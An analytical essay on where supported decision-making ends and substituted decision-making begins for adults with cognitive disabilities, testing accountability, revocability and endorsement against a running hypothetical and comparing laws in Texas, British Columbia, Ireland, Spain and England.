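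The line between supporting Ellen's decision and substituting for it is vague when she smiles in the flat and cries at home. Two honest people who know her well could disagree about whether she has decided anything. Better theory will not remove that disagreement, so the practical questions are who gets the benefit of the doubt and who else may examine the evidence.

Where Ellen gives no signal at all, her sister makes the decision, and calling it support conceals that. Ellen can still keep her legal capacity if this is admitted, because the law can go on recognising her as the holder of her rights while recording that somebody else chose on this occasion. The danger is that people will apply the new label to Ellen herself. If everyone comes to think of her as a woman who has a representative, they may stop trying the quieter room or the simpler question that would have got a response. The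 label should therefore apply only to single decisions. Ellen's sister may decide about the flat for her and, on the same evening, support her in choosing dinner. Barclay notes that attentive carers can often tell what people without speech like to eat, what music they enjoy and whom they want near them, and can treat those wishes as final.

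## Accountability, revocability and endorsement as the dividing line

Anyone who wants to keep the distinction between support and substitution has to say what separates them once help becomes intensive. Three features look more promising than neutrality, which no supporter achieves: whether the supporter has to justify what she does, whether the person being helped can undo a decision or dismiss her, and whether that person accepts the decision as their own.

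A criterion should at least classify the easy cases correctly. When Ellen talks through her Tuesdays and picks the flat over her sister's objection, her sister has supported her. When a guardian signs for the group home because it is cheaper, and Ellen protests, the guardian has substituted his decision for hers. A sister who arranges the move while Ellen reacts to nothing has also substituted her own decision. A good criterion should also show what has gone wrong in two mixed cases. In one, an obliging guardian signs for the flat because Ellen wants it. In the other, a scheming sister books the viewing for a cold, wet afternoon so that Ellen will pick the group home. Ellen lacks authority in the guardian's case, and she lacks much of the authorship in the sister's.

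### Five conditions against domination

McCarthy and Howard give the fullest account of such a criterion. They begin with Kristina Chew, whose autistic son Charlie speaks very little. Chew writes about him knowing that she "may be very wrong about what he experiences" and that he may never be able to correct her. She worries about replacing his voice with her own.

McCarthy and Howard's example of what to avoid is *Doe ex rel. Tarlow v. District of Columbia*, a 2007 ruling by a US federal appeals court. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, wrote that when patients have never had the mental capacity to make decisions about surgery, those decisions should rest on a good-faith belief about the patients' best interests, not on their known wishes. According to McCarthy and Howard, the patients had stated clear wishes about surgery.

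McCarthy and Howard's remedy draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom as non-domination. On this theory, a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because he could interfere whenever he liked and nobody could stop him. McCarthy and Howard apply the idea to decisions. A supporter dominates a person if she can redirect or frustrate decisions in which the person has a rightful say, without responding to that person's concerns, feelings and values. She may do a great deal for the person without dominating them, as long as she lacks that power.

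The supporter has to respond to what they call the person's evaluative perspective. This includes loves, aversions, lasting interests and habits of attention, whether or not the person can put them into words or has ever reflected on them. Someone who always turns towards music and away from crowds has one. On their account, the person endorses a decision when it meets three conditions:

1. The supporter can publicly justify the decision in terms of the person's evaluative perspective.
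2. The person has had an opportunity to contest both the decision and the supporter's authority to take part in it.
3. Nobody can interpret the person as contesting it.

Two further conditions keep endorsement possible over time:

4. The person has periodic opportunities to affirm that the supporter is the right one.
5. The person can refuse a particular supporter without giving reasons.

Suppose Ellen does not speak, but she pushes her plate away in noisy rooms and brightens when her friend arrives. Her sister proposes the flat with the friend. To justify this publicly, she has to tell Ellen, the housing officer and Ellen's support worker that Ellen eats better in quiet places and seeks out her friend, and that the group home has one dining room for twelve people. The rent alone would not be enough. The sister also could not draw up a shortlist by price and then use Ellen's tastes to choose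 from it, because McCarthy and Howard want the person's perspective to be part of the starting point, not a tiebreaker.

To give Ellen a chance to contest the move, somebody has to look for her objections. She might spend two evenings in the flat and one in the group home, with the support worker watching and her sister away for part of the time. If Ellen cries after an evening in the flat, and the worker thinks she is objecting, the decision has to wait until they better understand why she cried. Later, the worker checks every few months whether Ellen still goes to her sister willingly. If Ellen starts to turn away whenever her sister brings out the folder of photographs, they have to find her another supporter, and Ellen doesn't have to explain why.

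The test classifies both the cost-cutting guardian and the approach in *Doe* correctly. It works less well when the person is silent. Suppose that Ellen has the same clear tastes but cannot connect the visits with the idea of moving. Her sister can still justify the flat by those tastes and give her every opportunity to object, and Ellen will not object. All three conditions for endorsement then seem to hold, although Ellen has taken no position on moving. McCarthy and Howard acknowledge that the conditions "may seem fairly modest", but reply that a real possibility of objection requires a demanding process. That is true, but those demands fall on the sister. Her effort cannot amount to Ellen's acceptance, so "no known objection" would be a more accurate name for this result than "endorsement".

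Silence is weak evidence of endorsement, even from people who can object. *Transitioning to long-term care for older adults with intellectual disabilities*, a review of research on such moves, describes a study whose participants did not see themselves as decision-makers and submitted to the advice of staff and relatives. An observer who looked only for protest would have concluded that they were content.

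The third parties who are supposed to catch such mistakes also have limited power. McCarthy and Howard want doctors, advocates and social workers to form their own view of the person's perspective and to challenge a supporter whose account doesn't match it. But if the disagreement can't be resolved, they think there is some obligation to defer to the supporter. Deferring is sensible when the supporter knows the person best, but it makes the outside check weakest when only the supporter can interpret the person, which is when the check is most needed.

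### The case against a transparent supporter

McCarthy and Howard offer these conditions as an alternative to Silvers and Francis's mental prosthesis, in which the supporter carries out the person's own thinking. Silvers and Francis want the supporter to remove her own personality from the result, and they prefer someone whose identity is not invested in the role. Under their model, Ellen's sister would have to keep quiet about her view that the flat is too far away.

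One objection is that people often trust a supporter because of who she is. They value her judgment, which may come from her own experience, and her concern for how their lives go. If Ellen wants her sister's opinion, a sister who withholds it is ignoring one of Ellen's wishes. Other people may prefer a detached helper, and McCarthy and Howard would let each person choose.

They also find a tension in the original proposal. Silvers and Francis expect supporters to explore alternatives energetically and to help people move from hopeless plans to feasible ones. That takes imagination and judgment, and a supporter trying to be invisible may do it badly.

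The comparison with sport, which Silvers and Francis use to set limits on support, also fails. Athletics allows running blades but not wheels because a sprint is meant to be a fair test of running. Ellen isn't competing with anyone to make a good decision, so it doesn't matter whether her method resembles other people's. Besides, most people deliberate with others, as Silvers and Francis say. A supporter who thinks of herself as replacing a missing part may also focus on what Ellen can't do and overlook her abilities.

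McCarthy and Howard suggest the octopus as a better model. Its arms explore with some independence while its central brain coordinates them, and we still attribute what they do to the octopus. The model allows for an inventive supporter, but an octopus's arm has no plans for the octopus, whereas Ellen's sister may want her to live nearby. The model therefore does little to address Chew's worry.

*AJOB Neuroscience*, which published the article, also printed commentaries that discussed the metaphor, including *Supported Decision Making "Adaptive Suit" for Non-Dominating Mental Scaffolding* (2023) and Shu Ishida's *Mental Prosthesis Strikes Back*. Defenders of the prosthesis can reasonably reply that although nobody can become transparent, a supporter who tries to may notice when she is attributing her own wishes to Ellen. McCarthy and Howard concede that their account gives the supporter's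 perspective more potential influence, but they are comfortable with this because most patients also rely on other people's recommendations. Ellen's sister can reduce the risk by saying that she dislikes the bus ride and making clear that this is her own view, not Ellen's.

McCarthy and Howard make a second concession that is harder to accept. A patient without a disability can listen to her family and then ask them to leave the room while she decides. Their account doesn't guarantee Ellen that power, only that her perspective predominates in the result. They would remove the inequality by questioning whether independence is the right ideal for anybody. But unless other patients lose the power to send their families out, Ellen still has less power than they do. A simpler solution is to add that she may decide alone whenever she can and wants to. The idea of non-domination allows this, and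 McCarthy and Howard call independent control a live option for many patients with intellectual disabilities.

### Whether non-domination is substituted judgment renamed

If the supporter articulates the person's perspective and does some of the reasoning, she looks much like a substitute who tries to choose as the person would have. McCarthy and Howard give three answers to this objection.

A substitute and a supporter need different evidence. Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson (2025), in *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths*, discuss what the philosopher Daniel Brudney calls the Hypothetical Question: which treatment would the patient choose in this situation? A substitute can answer it without any contact with the patient, whereas McCarthy and Howard's supporter has to find out what the person wants now. McCarthy and Howard also doubt that the hypothetical answer is a good guide,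 because Charlie's preferences might differ greatly from those of an imagined Charlie with full information and different abilities.

Their second answer is that substituted judgment treats the substitute's interpretation as authoritative, whereas their supporter must defend her interpretation to the patient and the medical team. The third is that a substitute may consult others but makes the final decision alone. Others can normally object only if she exceeds her authority or seems unfit for the role. In a collaborative process, the patient and third parties can dispute the decision itself.

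Of the three answers, the one about evidence best separates the approaches, but it works only if there is something to find out. If Ellen gives no sign about moving, her sister can only ask the Hypothetical Question. The other two answers then describe a substitute who has to explain herself and accept challenges. That is better than a substitute who doesn't, but a legislature could impose the same duties on guardians without turning them into supporters. So the objection largely succeeds for people who can't respond to the decision, though it fails for those who can.

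### Accountable to whom, and for what

Accountability alone cannot distinguish supporters from guardians, because guardians are accountable too. In many places a guardian has to report to a court, which can remove him. An informal supporter like Ellen's sister may report to nobody. If supervision were the test, the guardian would count as the better supporter.

What someone has to account for matters more. A guardian who has to show a judge that Ellen is safe and her money is intact can do so without mentioning what she wants. Under McCarthy and Howard's first condition, he would have to explain why the group home suited her, given her attachments and dislikes. The cost-cutting guardian fails that condition, and so does the scheming sister, who could hardly tell the housing officer why she chose a wet afternoon. But the obliging guardian passes easily, since he can tell anyone who asks that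 he took the flat because Ellen wanted it.

The remaining difference is whether he answers to Ellen. A guardian can explain himself to her and still go ahead if she rejects the explanation, but a supporter who answers to her has to stop. Accountability to a person therefore depends on that person's power to refuse, without which it is only a duty to explain.

Accountability to others serves a different purpose. Advice from an unsupervised friend can still be support, so a single decision may be Ellen's own even if no outsider reviews it. But if Ellen depends on her sister for every decision and nobody else asks questions, she is in the position of the slave with the kind master. In *A Civic Republican Analysis of Mental Capacity Law*, O'Shea uses the same theory of freedom to argue that capacity laws create arbitrary power, which can lead to servility and insecurity. Unsupervised support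 can have the same effect, because someone who relies on one person's goodwill has a reason to keep that person happy and may begin to want whatever pleases them.

Public justification also has a drawback. McCarthy and Howard, drawing on Chew, warn that a translator can lose the original by serving the audience. A housing officer understands "close to her day centre" better than "she likes the sound of the lift". If the sister gives the reason that officials will recognise, her account becomes more persuasive but less faithful to Ellen. Recordings and notes of what Ellen did would help, because other people could then compare the sister's explanation with Ellen's behaviour.

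### Revocability and the power to use it

Revocability separates the obliging guardian from a supporter. Ellen has the flat only as long as the guardian agrees with her. She may be able to ask a court to end the guardianship, but she would have to persuade it. Under McCarthy and Howard's fifth condition, she can drop a supporter without persuading anyone.

The power to undo a decision is less important than the power to end the support arrangement. Nobody can reverse an amputation, but a patient who agrees to one has still made her own decision. If a decision had to be reversible to count as the person's own, no supported person could decide about major surgery or the sale of a house. Reversibility is more useful as a precaution. When Ellen's signals are unclear, a month's trial in the flat is safer than a two-year lease because misreading them would do less damage.

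Revocability also does not make someone the author of a decision. An investor can dismiss her fund manager at any time, but the manager still picks the shares. She has kept her authority and delegated the content, which is reasonable if she knows she has done so. The scheming sister's case differs because Ellen doesn't know. Ellen could reject the group home at any time, but that power is of little use to her while she is unaware that there is anything to reject.

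Some people have the power to change supporters but can't use it in practice. Ellen may not understand that she has it. Or she may understand but depend on her sister for meals, lifts and company, so that dismissing her would leave Ellen much worse off than putting up with a bad decision. And if only her sister can interpret Ellen's signals, an official's yearly meeting to ask Ellen whether she is happy with her supporter achieves nothing, because her sister translates the answer.

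McCarthy and Howard's periodic reaffirmation is a partial remedy, since Ellen does not have to start the conversation herself. It would work better if someone other than her sister asked the question, and if a second person knew Ellen well enough to recognise a refusal. She also needs someone else to turn to if she refuses. If the only alternative is a court-appointed stranger, her willingness to keep her sister shows very little about how good the support is.

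### Endorsement at the time, on reflection, and with the facts

Accountability and revocability mostly concern authority. Endorsement comes closer to authorship, because it connects the decision with what the person values. Francis (2021), in *Supported Decision-making*, separates two questions about endorsement: what makes a decision the person's own, and how anyone else can know what the person judges to be good. A theory can answer the first without answering the second.

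The best-known theory of ownership comes from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt distinguishes wanting something from wanting to have that want. A drug addict who hates his craving and one who is glad of it both want the drug, but only the willing addict identifies with the desire that moves him. On this view, Ellen's wish for the flat is fully hers if she also wants to act on that wish.

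Frankfurt's test is too demanding for many supported people, who have strong desires but may never step back to assess them. A manipulator can also get someone to pass it. A controlling carer who asks "are you really sure?" for twenty years may teach someone both to want to stay at home and to approve of that desire. She then passes the test, although the carer has shaped both the desire and the approval. McCarthy and Howard's evaluative perspective requires only stable loves and aversions, so it includes people who don't assess their own desires. It does not solve the problem of manipulation, because a carer can shape those loves and aversions too.

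A supporter can also influence acceptance over a much shorter period. Collins, in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes a reply to Cass Sunstein, who helped originate nudging, about a patient called Thomas. Thomas agrees to an operation if the doctor emphasises its benefits and refuses if the doctor steers him the other way, and in both cases he thinks he has decided well. Sunstein concludes that either nudge makes Thomas better off by his own judgment. According to the reply, Thomas approves because he is still thinking within the doctor's framing when he chooses. His approval therefore can't show which framing served him better, and Ellen's smile as she signs is weak evidence for the same reason.

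Waiting before asking whether someone approves of a decision helps somewhat, because a week later Thomas may have thought about the risks and Ellen may have talked to someone other than her sister. But people get used to where they live, so Ellen's contentment after a year in the group home may result from the move and not show that she chose it. People can also give sincere reasons for choices they never made, a finding known as choice blindness. Approval on reflection is therefore better evidence than immediate approval mainly when the person has encountered the alternatives in the meantime.

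In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), John Christman holds roughly that a desire or value is a person's own if they would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how they came to have it, provided that nothing distorts the reflection. If Ellen discovers that her sister had the heating turned off and says "you tricked me", she has disowned her choice, but it is still hers if she shrugs and says that she would have hated the flat in July as well. The test also explains why David's choice was still his own when his partner openly shortlisted restaurants for him.

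Of the three kinds of endorsement, this one is the hardest for a supporter to fake. It is also the hardest for many supported people to give, because understanding how someone arranged a choice can be more difficult than making it. Christman's test is hypothetical, so it does not require Ellen to carry out the reflection. But then someone has to estimate how she would react if she did, which is the Hypothetical Question again and the kind of reconstruction the theory was meant to protect her from.

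A more practical test can provide some of the same information. Someone other than the sister can offer Ellen the choice again, but show her the flat on a sunny day, present the group home first, and include the option of staying put. If her answer changes with the presentation, nobody yet knows what she wants. If it stays the same, her sister's framing probably did not determine it. Ellen doesn't have to understand what her sister did, and she can respond without speech. However, someone anxious to please may take a repeated question as a hint that the first answer was wrong, and a preference instilled over years will stay the same even when the options are presented differently.

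Relational theories of autonomy hold that people become able to govern themselves through relationships with others, but they differ in what they require of those relationships. Andrea Westlund's *Rethinking Relational Autonomy* (2009) requires a readiness to answer for one's commitments when someone challenges them. This would count against a person who simply repeats what her supporter thinks, though it favours people who can hold a conversation. Marina Oshana's *Personal Autonomy and Society* (1998) puts more weight on a person's actual position. A contented slave may endorse everything about his life and still lack autonomy, because others control it. Oshana's requirement ties endorsement to revocability, since Ellen's acceptance counts for more if she could have refused and got her way.

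Under all these theories, a decision can be Ellen's even though her sister helped to form it. But they give no reason to think that closeness alone makes a relationship good for autonomy. A devoted sister may know Ellen's wishes better than anyone and also be the person Ellen finds hardest to disappoint.

### What the criteria classify together

The bioethicist Ben Schwan's distinction between authenticity and sovereignty helps explain why no single criterion is enough. A choice is authentic if it fits a person's commitments, and she has sovereignty if she controls what is hers to control. Schwan argues that neither alone can explain why a patient's capacity to decide matters. The same seems true of support. The obliging guardian's decision is authentic, but Ellen has no control over it. The scheming sister leaves Ellen in control of a choice that may not fit her commitments.

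The table applies the versions of the criteria that survived the objections above: justification to Ellen in her own terms, a power to refuse that she can actually use, and acceptance that persists when someone else presents the options differently.

| Case | Justified to Ellen in her terms | Ellen can refuse | Acceptance survives reframing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellen picks the flat over her sister's objection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
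| Guardian picks the group home on cost, and Ellen protests | No | No | No |
| Sister arranges the move, and Ellen reacts to nothing | No | No | No |
| Guardian takes the flat because Ellen wants it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sister stages the viewing, and Ellen picks the group home | No | Yes, but without knowing the facts | Probably not |

Together the criteria sort the three easy cases correctly and show what is missing in the other two. Those two need different remedies, which a single label would hide. The obliging guardian should give Ellen the final say, and the scheming sister should show her the flat again with the heating on.

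The criteria work less well as a strict definition. Many people take a friend's advice without asking for a justification, and would be annoyed to learn how an advertisement had influenced them, but their decisions are still their own. Requiring all three features every time would hold disabled people to a standard that nobody else has to meet, which is the UN committee's complaint about capacity tests. It is fairer to place the demands on the supporter and to increase them with the stakes and the person's dependence on the supporter, so that Ellen's sister faces few demands when the decision is about lunch.

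Of the three, a usable power to refuse is the best candidate for the line between supporting and substituting a decision, because it determines what happens when Ellen and her helper disagree. Endorsement is evidence about whose decision it was, and it comes in degrees. Accountability lets other people discover that Ellen's refusals have no effect, or that her choices always suit her sister.

### People the criteria leave out

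McCarthy and Howard limit their account mainly to people whose activity clearly indicates an evaluative perspective. They add that this activity need not look like communication to most observers, so their account covers more people than one that required speech. It still excludes anyone whose behaviour doesn't indicate such a perspective and, in practice, anyone whose indications only one person claims to recognise.

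It also fits awkwardly with dementia. Suppose a woman said all her life that she would never leave her house, and now seems happier in a care home. Her family could justify keeping her at home by her old values or letting her stay in the care home by her present ones, and she may not remember having held the old ones. McCarthy and Howard note that substitutes are usually told to disregard what a formerly capable patient expresses now and to reconstruct what she would have thought. They themselves emphasize present wishes instead. The five conditions would stop her family from ignoring her current contentment, but they do not settle how much her earlier wish should count.

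People with disorders of consciousness are a more extreme case. Some patients who appear unresponsive may be able to answer simple questions through brain imaging. *Empowering the voiceless. Disorders of consciousness, neuroimaging and supported decision-making* suggests that support may enable such patients to make medical decisions or, failing that, to have their voices heard as one factor among others. In the second case, someone else weighs the patient's answer, so on Barclay's definition that person is a surrogate, even if everyone calls the process support.

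Iriss, a Scottish social services organisation, concludes that some forms of substitute decision-making will probably have to remain. Barclay goes further and argues that for people with lifelong severe or profound cognitive disabilities, deciding for them often expresses more respect than supported decision-making does. Barclay's claim is plausible where support would mean inventing a view for someone, but less plausible as a rule for the whole group, because a person who can't form a view about surgery may have firm views about who touches her.

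Even when Ellen reacts to nothing, the criteria can guide whoever decides for her. Her sister can record that she, not Ellen, made the decision, explain it to someone with the power to intervene, and arrange a trial month instead of a permanent move. Ellen showed no response to the photographs, but she may respond to living in the flat. If she stops eating there, or sleeps better than she has in years, her sister will have new evidence, and Ellen's response can inform the next decision.

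## How statutes and courts separate supporters from substitutes

Legislators have to draw a clear line between support and substitution, because a landlord or a surgeon needs to know whose decision to follow. Several legislatures have now passed laws recognizing supporters, so there is some evidence about whether legislators can draw a workable line. Four designs are worth comparing on who appoints the helper, who makes the final decision, who can end the arrangement and who monitors it.

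### Four designs

In 2015 Texas became the first US state to recognise supported decision-making agreements. An adult with a disability signs a form naming a supporter, who may collect information, explain the options and tell others what the adult has decided, but may not make the decision. *Legislating Supported Decision-Making* (Kohn, 2021) counted ten states and the District of Columbia with such laws by March 2021. By late 2024 eighteen states and the District had them.

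Under British Columbia's Representation Agreement Act, in force since 2000, the same agreement can allow a representative to help an adult decide or to decide on the adult's behalf. An adult can sign the standard version even if they could not make an ordinary contract. The factors for judging whether they can sign include whether they communicate a wish to have a representative, show preferences, express approval or disapproval of other people, and trust the person named. A woman who brightens when her sister arrives and turns away from strangers might qualify. Her representative must follow her current wishes where that is reasonable, then her earlier wishes, then her known values, and only then her best interests.

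Ireland separates the roles that British Columbia combines. Its Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, most of which took effect in April 2023, abolished wardship, a form of full guardianship dating from 1871. *Young people who are non-speaking, sometimes speaking or communicate differently* (De Bhailís, 2025) describes the three tiers the Act created. A decision-making assistant only helps the person decide, while a co-decision-maker decides jointly with them. If a court finds that someone lacks capacity for particular decisions, it may appoint a decision-making representative to make those decisions.

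Spain's Act 8/2021 abolished judicial declarations of incapacity and the guardianship of adults. People can choose their own supporters in a notarial deed, and that choice takes priority over any court arrangement. Informal help that relatives already give ranks second. A court appoints a *curador*, or curator, only if such help is missing or inadequate. The curator normally assists, but in exceptional cases the court can also authorize the curator to represent the person.

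| Arrangement | Who appoints the helper | Who has the last word | Who can end it | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas agreement | The person | The person | Either party | Nobody routinely |
| British Columbia standard agreement | The person | The representative, who must follow the person's wishes if reasonable | The person, by written notice | A monitor, for some agreements about money |
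| Irish assistant | The person | The person | Either party | Decision Support Service, a public body |
| Irish co-decision-maker | The person | Both together | Either party | Decision Support Service |
| Irish representative | A court | The representative, within the court's order | The court | The court and the Decision Support Service |
| Spanish voluntary support | The person | Depends on the deed | The person | Whoever the deed names |
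| Spanish curator | A court | The person, or the curator if the court grants representation | The court | The court |

Helpers can usually overrule the person if a court appointed them, but not if the person chose them. The main exception is British Columbia, where a representative chosen by the person may disregard an unreasonable wish, though the person can then revoke the agreement. Spain's court-appointed curators who only assist appear to be an exception in the other direction, but a ruling discussed below makes that doubtful.

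The statutes also differ in who qualifies. In Ireland, a doctor and a second health professional must state that the person has the capacity to enter a co-decision-making agreement. Someone who passes British Columbia's test by showing trust and preferences could easily fail Ireland's, and would then have only informal help or a court-appointed representative. A statute that defines support clearly can therefore exclude the people who need the most help.

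Two US states regulate when a supporter becomes a substitute. Under health-care laws that Delaware adopted in 2024 and Utah in 2025, a patient who can decide with support has capacity. If the patient cannot decide even with support, and has not appointed an agent, the supporter has priority to act as surrogate. The supporter can also object to the finding of incapacity, which forces a second opinion. The change of role is at least visible, because someone has to make a finding of incapacity first. But the supporter is both the person best placed to object and the one who gains the power to decide if nobody objects.

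### When two people must agree

Irish co-decision-making is the hardest of these arrangements to classify as support or substitution. Suppose Ellen appoints her sister as co-decision-maker for housing, and Ellen wants the flat but her sister does not. Ellen cannot take the flat alone, whereas she would have the final say if her sister were a supporter on Barclay's definition. But her sister cannot move her into the group home alone, which a substitute could do.

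The Act limits the sister's veto by requiring her to go along with what Ellen wants unless she can reasonably foresee serious harm to Ellen or someone else. She can't refuse to sign because she dislikes the bus ride, but she could if the landlord had convictions for assaulting tenants. Ellen therefore has nearly the authority of a supported person unless serious harm is reasonably foreseeable, in which case neither of them can act without the other.

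Joint authority also protects Ellen much better against having things done to her than against being kept from doing things. If she refuses an operation, her sister cannot consent for her, and the operation does not happen. If she wants to leave her parents' house and her sister blocks every lease, Ellen stays where she is, which is what her sister wanted. The power to refuse is otherwise the best candidate for the line between supporters and substitutes, but here it gives Ellen only part of the protection she needs.

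Support and substitution are therefore not enough to classify who has authority to decide. A third category, shared authority, already exists in law, as in joint accounts that need two signatures and companies that need two directors. It would be misleading to count co-decision-making as support simply because the person agreed to it. By agreeing, Ellen gives up the power to act alone on the matters it covers, and she should know this before she signs.

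The third category doesn't support the critics' argument that the line collapses, because lawyers can say exactly what an assistant, a co-decision-maker and a representative may each do when Ellen disagrees. They have more difficulty when a sister never needs to use her veto because Ellen has learned not to ask for anything her sister would refuse.

### Whom the American statutes empower

Kohn argues that the US statutes give more to supporters and third parties than to the people being supported. People can already ask a sister for advice without a statute, and a state that tried to stop them would probably violate the First Amendment. In most of the states she reviewed, the only new right the supported person gained was to have the supporter keep their information confidential. Texas went further, requiring supporters to act loyally and in good faith and to avoid conflicts of interest.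 Kohn considers this the most meaningful right in any of the statutes, but notes that guardians have long owed the same kind of duty.

In Alaska, Delaware and Nevada, a supporter could enforce a decision without the person's involvement or consent. Kohn imagines a supporter who dislikes one of the person's friends. After a quarrel, the person says he never wants to see the friend again, so the supporter blocks the friend's number and tells the friend not to visit. Most people would make up within a week, but this man would have to realise what his supporter had done and reverse it. A supporter could also keep raising the subject until she got the answer she wanted, and then never mention it again.

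Banks, doctors and other third parties gained immunity when they relied on an agreement in good faith. Texas required them to rely on it, without exception. A bank clerk who suspects that the supporter made the "decision" therefore has little reason to ask questions. In North Dakota, the supporter was also immune from the supported person's claims of ordinary negligence.

Ending an agreement could be harder than starting one. Alaska required two witnesses or a notary, and the person also had to notify the supporter in person, by certified mail or electronically. Indiana, Louisiana and Rhode Island required the person to end the agreement in writing. Before these laws, someone could end an informal arrangement by no longer asking for help. Kohn adds that some people could not produce the required document or complete the required notice.

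Kohn's argument is about what the statutes permit supporters to do, and it does not show how often they do it. Formal recognition may also have benefits that a list of rights doesn't show. For example, a doctor who would have insisted on a guardian may listen to a patient who produces a signed agreement. But Kohn also reports that a woman with an intellectual disability worried doctors would become less willing to listen to her if she came without a supporter. A statute could plausibly have both effects, on different doctors.

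The enforcement powers are harder to defend. Kohn points out that the statutes allow their use even when strangers can understand the person, though advocates present them as a way to communicate decisions when strangers can't. The powers also weaken the feature that made these agreements a form of support. If Ellen has changed her mind about the flat and her sister can still hold the landlord to last month's answer, Ellen's present wish no longer decides the matter.

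Kohn also objects that campaigners tend to compare guardianship as courts practise it with support as it ought to be. Every US state allows limited guardianship, which transfers only some decisions. The uniform act that Washington and Maine have adopted generally requires guardians to choose as the adult would have chosen. She concedes that full guardianships remain much more common than limited ones, and that many guardians probably don't involve the person meaningfully.

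She places both arrangements on one continuum, which runs from decisions unaffected by other people's values and preferences to decisions unaffected by the person's own. Successful support belongs near the middle, and guardianship further towards control by others. The scale measures authorship and is compatible with a sharp difference in authority. A considerate guardian and a domineering supporter may be close together on it, but only the guardian can lawfully go ahead over the person's objection.

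She proposes that states stop giving supporters a legal status of their own. States could instead forbid courts from taking away a person's right to make decisions they can make with support, make it easier to authorise the sharing of information, and build public systems of support. Ellen's sister would then have no document to show the landlord, and Ellen would keep the right to decide.

### The man who did not want support

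The first hard case under Spain's reform came within days. The Supreme Court's *Sentencia 589/2021, de 8 de septiembre de 2021* (2021) describes a man of 66, called Damaso in the published text, who lived alone in Oviedo and filled his flat with objects and food from rubbish bins. He had not seen a doctor for years. His neighbours wrote to the prosecutors, who asked a court to arrange support. He opposed this, saying he had no illness that would justify it.

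The first court recorded that he answered every question precisely and coherently. He said he took only things in good condition and saved money by not spending it, and he mentioned a €150,000 deposit and several properties. A forensic doctor diagnosed Diogenes syndrome, a pattern of hoarding and extreme self-neglect, with a possible personality disorder. The court found that this had not created any immediate danger to him or others, but it made the regional government his guardian for one purpose and authorised it to enter and clean the flat as often as it thought fit. The appeal court agreed, and noted that the smell reached the building's entrance.

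The Supreme Court ruled five days after the new Act came into force. The judges cancelled the finding about Damaso's capacity, replaced the guardian with a curator and upheld the cleaning. They added some of the prosecutors' proposals, which had included medical treatment and a review every six months. In principle, the curator would not need power to represent him.

The judges had to explain how support could be lawful when the person flatly refused it. They pointed out that when someone opposes a proposed measure, Spanish procedure ends the informal hearing and sends the case to trial. They reasoned that a trial would be pointless unless the court could impose support against the person's will. This argument is weak because a spouse or another relative may also oppose the measure, so the trial would have a purpose even if the person's own refusal were always final.

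Their other argument, which is stronger, is that the disorder itself kept Damaso from seeing what was happening to him, and that standing by out of respect for his stated wishes would be "social cruelty". A Spanish commentary, *Modificación de la capacidad de las personas con la Ley 8/2021*, similarly defends assistance against a person's will when going without it is causing serious deterioration and the disorder keeps the person from being clearly aware of the situation. On this view, the curator is helping Damaso recover abilities that the illness took from him. He also keeps control of his savings and everything else outside the order, which he would have lost under the old full guardianship.

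These may be good reasons for intervening, but they do not make the intervention support. Damaso had decided that nobody should clean his flat, and on this one matter the court substituted its own decision that somebody should. He could not dismiss the curator, although the UN committee requires that people be able to refuse support, and Barclay defines a supporter as someone who treats the person's will as final. The curator had no power to represent him, but that makes little difference, because a curator who can enter over his objection does not need to sign anything in his name.

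An accurate label would also have raised the question of whose benefit the court was acting for, which talk of support tends to hide. Much of the evidence concerned the neighbours. Public-health rules that apply to every occupier could deal with a smell on the stairs without any finding about the occupier's mind. Those rules would not have got Damaso to a doctor, so the argument from cruelty still matters for that part of the order.

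The ruling did not make overriding a person's will the general rule in Spain. Serrano and de Borja, in *La Convención de las Naciones Unidas sobre los derecho de las personas*, discuss Diogenes syndrome among "extreme disorders" and list two Supreme Court rulings from October and November 2021 as cases in which the person's will prevailed. Spanish judges can evidently distinguish following someone's will from overriding it, but in Damaso's case they used the same word for both.

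### Support and control in England

England has no supporter statute like these four, but it has gone without guardianship for longer. Bartlett (2020), in *At the Interface Between Paradigms*, notes that English courts have had no way since 1959 to remove an adult's capacity for personal decisions in advance, and he thinks few problems have followed. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person can lack capacity only for a particular decision at a particular time. England's experience is evidence against the claim that a legal system needs a class of people without capacity, although the Act still lets others decide for a person who fails the capacity test.

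Bartlett finds support and control entangled in the Act. Whoever decides in a person's best interests must encourage that person to take part and try to improve their ability to do so. Psychiatrists may likewise give medication to restore someone's autonomy, and a court has required a person with a learning disability to take relationship training before having sex. Someone leaving an institution may need intrusive daily help to live outside it. Bartlett sees no obvious difficulty if people want these things, but if they object, the same measure with the same aim becomes coercion.

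Bartlett's examples show that a statute cannot define support by listing kinds of help, because a cleaner, a course or a daily visit can be either support or substitution, depending on whether the person may say no. He also acknowledges that if nothing is imposed, some people will not reach the level of independence that the convention promises them. Damaso's case has the same structure.

Even the purpose of the capacity test depends on whether the Act offers support or authorises control. If it offers support, the test excludes people who want help but are too capable to qualify. If it authorises control, the test exposes people to that control because of a disability. Bartlett points to a partial solution in the Care Act 2014, which provides an advocate for anyone who would have "substantial difficulty" taking part in planning their care, without requiring a finding of incapacity.

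He also suggests removing the objective factors from the best interests test, so that only the person's own wishes and values count. The resulting arrangement would resemble ordinary agency, in which one person acts on another's instructions. Once Ellen has chosen the flat, her agent could negotiate the rent, sign the contract and book the van. Lawyers and banks already understand agents, and nobody thinks an estate agent has substituted their own decision for a client's decision to sell.

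Agency fits that case well because Ellen has given an instruction. It is less useful when she smiles in the flat and cries at home. Bartlett accepts that a mechanism like the present one might still be needed to appoint an agent for a person who cannot communicate a choice. That agent would lack the instructions that normally justify the title. Bartlett also warns that following people's wishes will lead to some bad decisions that the objective factors were meant to prevent, and that nobody knows whether these would outnumber the bad decisions substitutes make now.

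### What the UN committee finds in reformed systems

The UN committee regularly concludes that countries have kept substitution under new names. The International Disability Alliance's compilation includes a 2023 finding on Georgia that many people whom the law classed as "support recipients" were in "de facto guardianship". In 2024 the committee found substitution in Azerbaijani measures "purported to provide persons with disabilities with support". It also objected that courts in Argentina restricted a person's legal capacity by designating a supporter.

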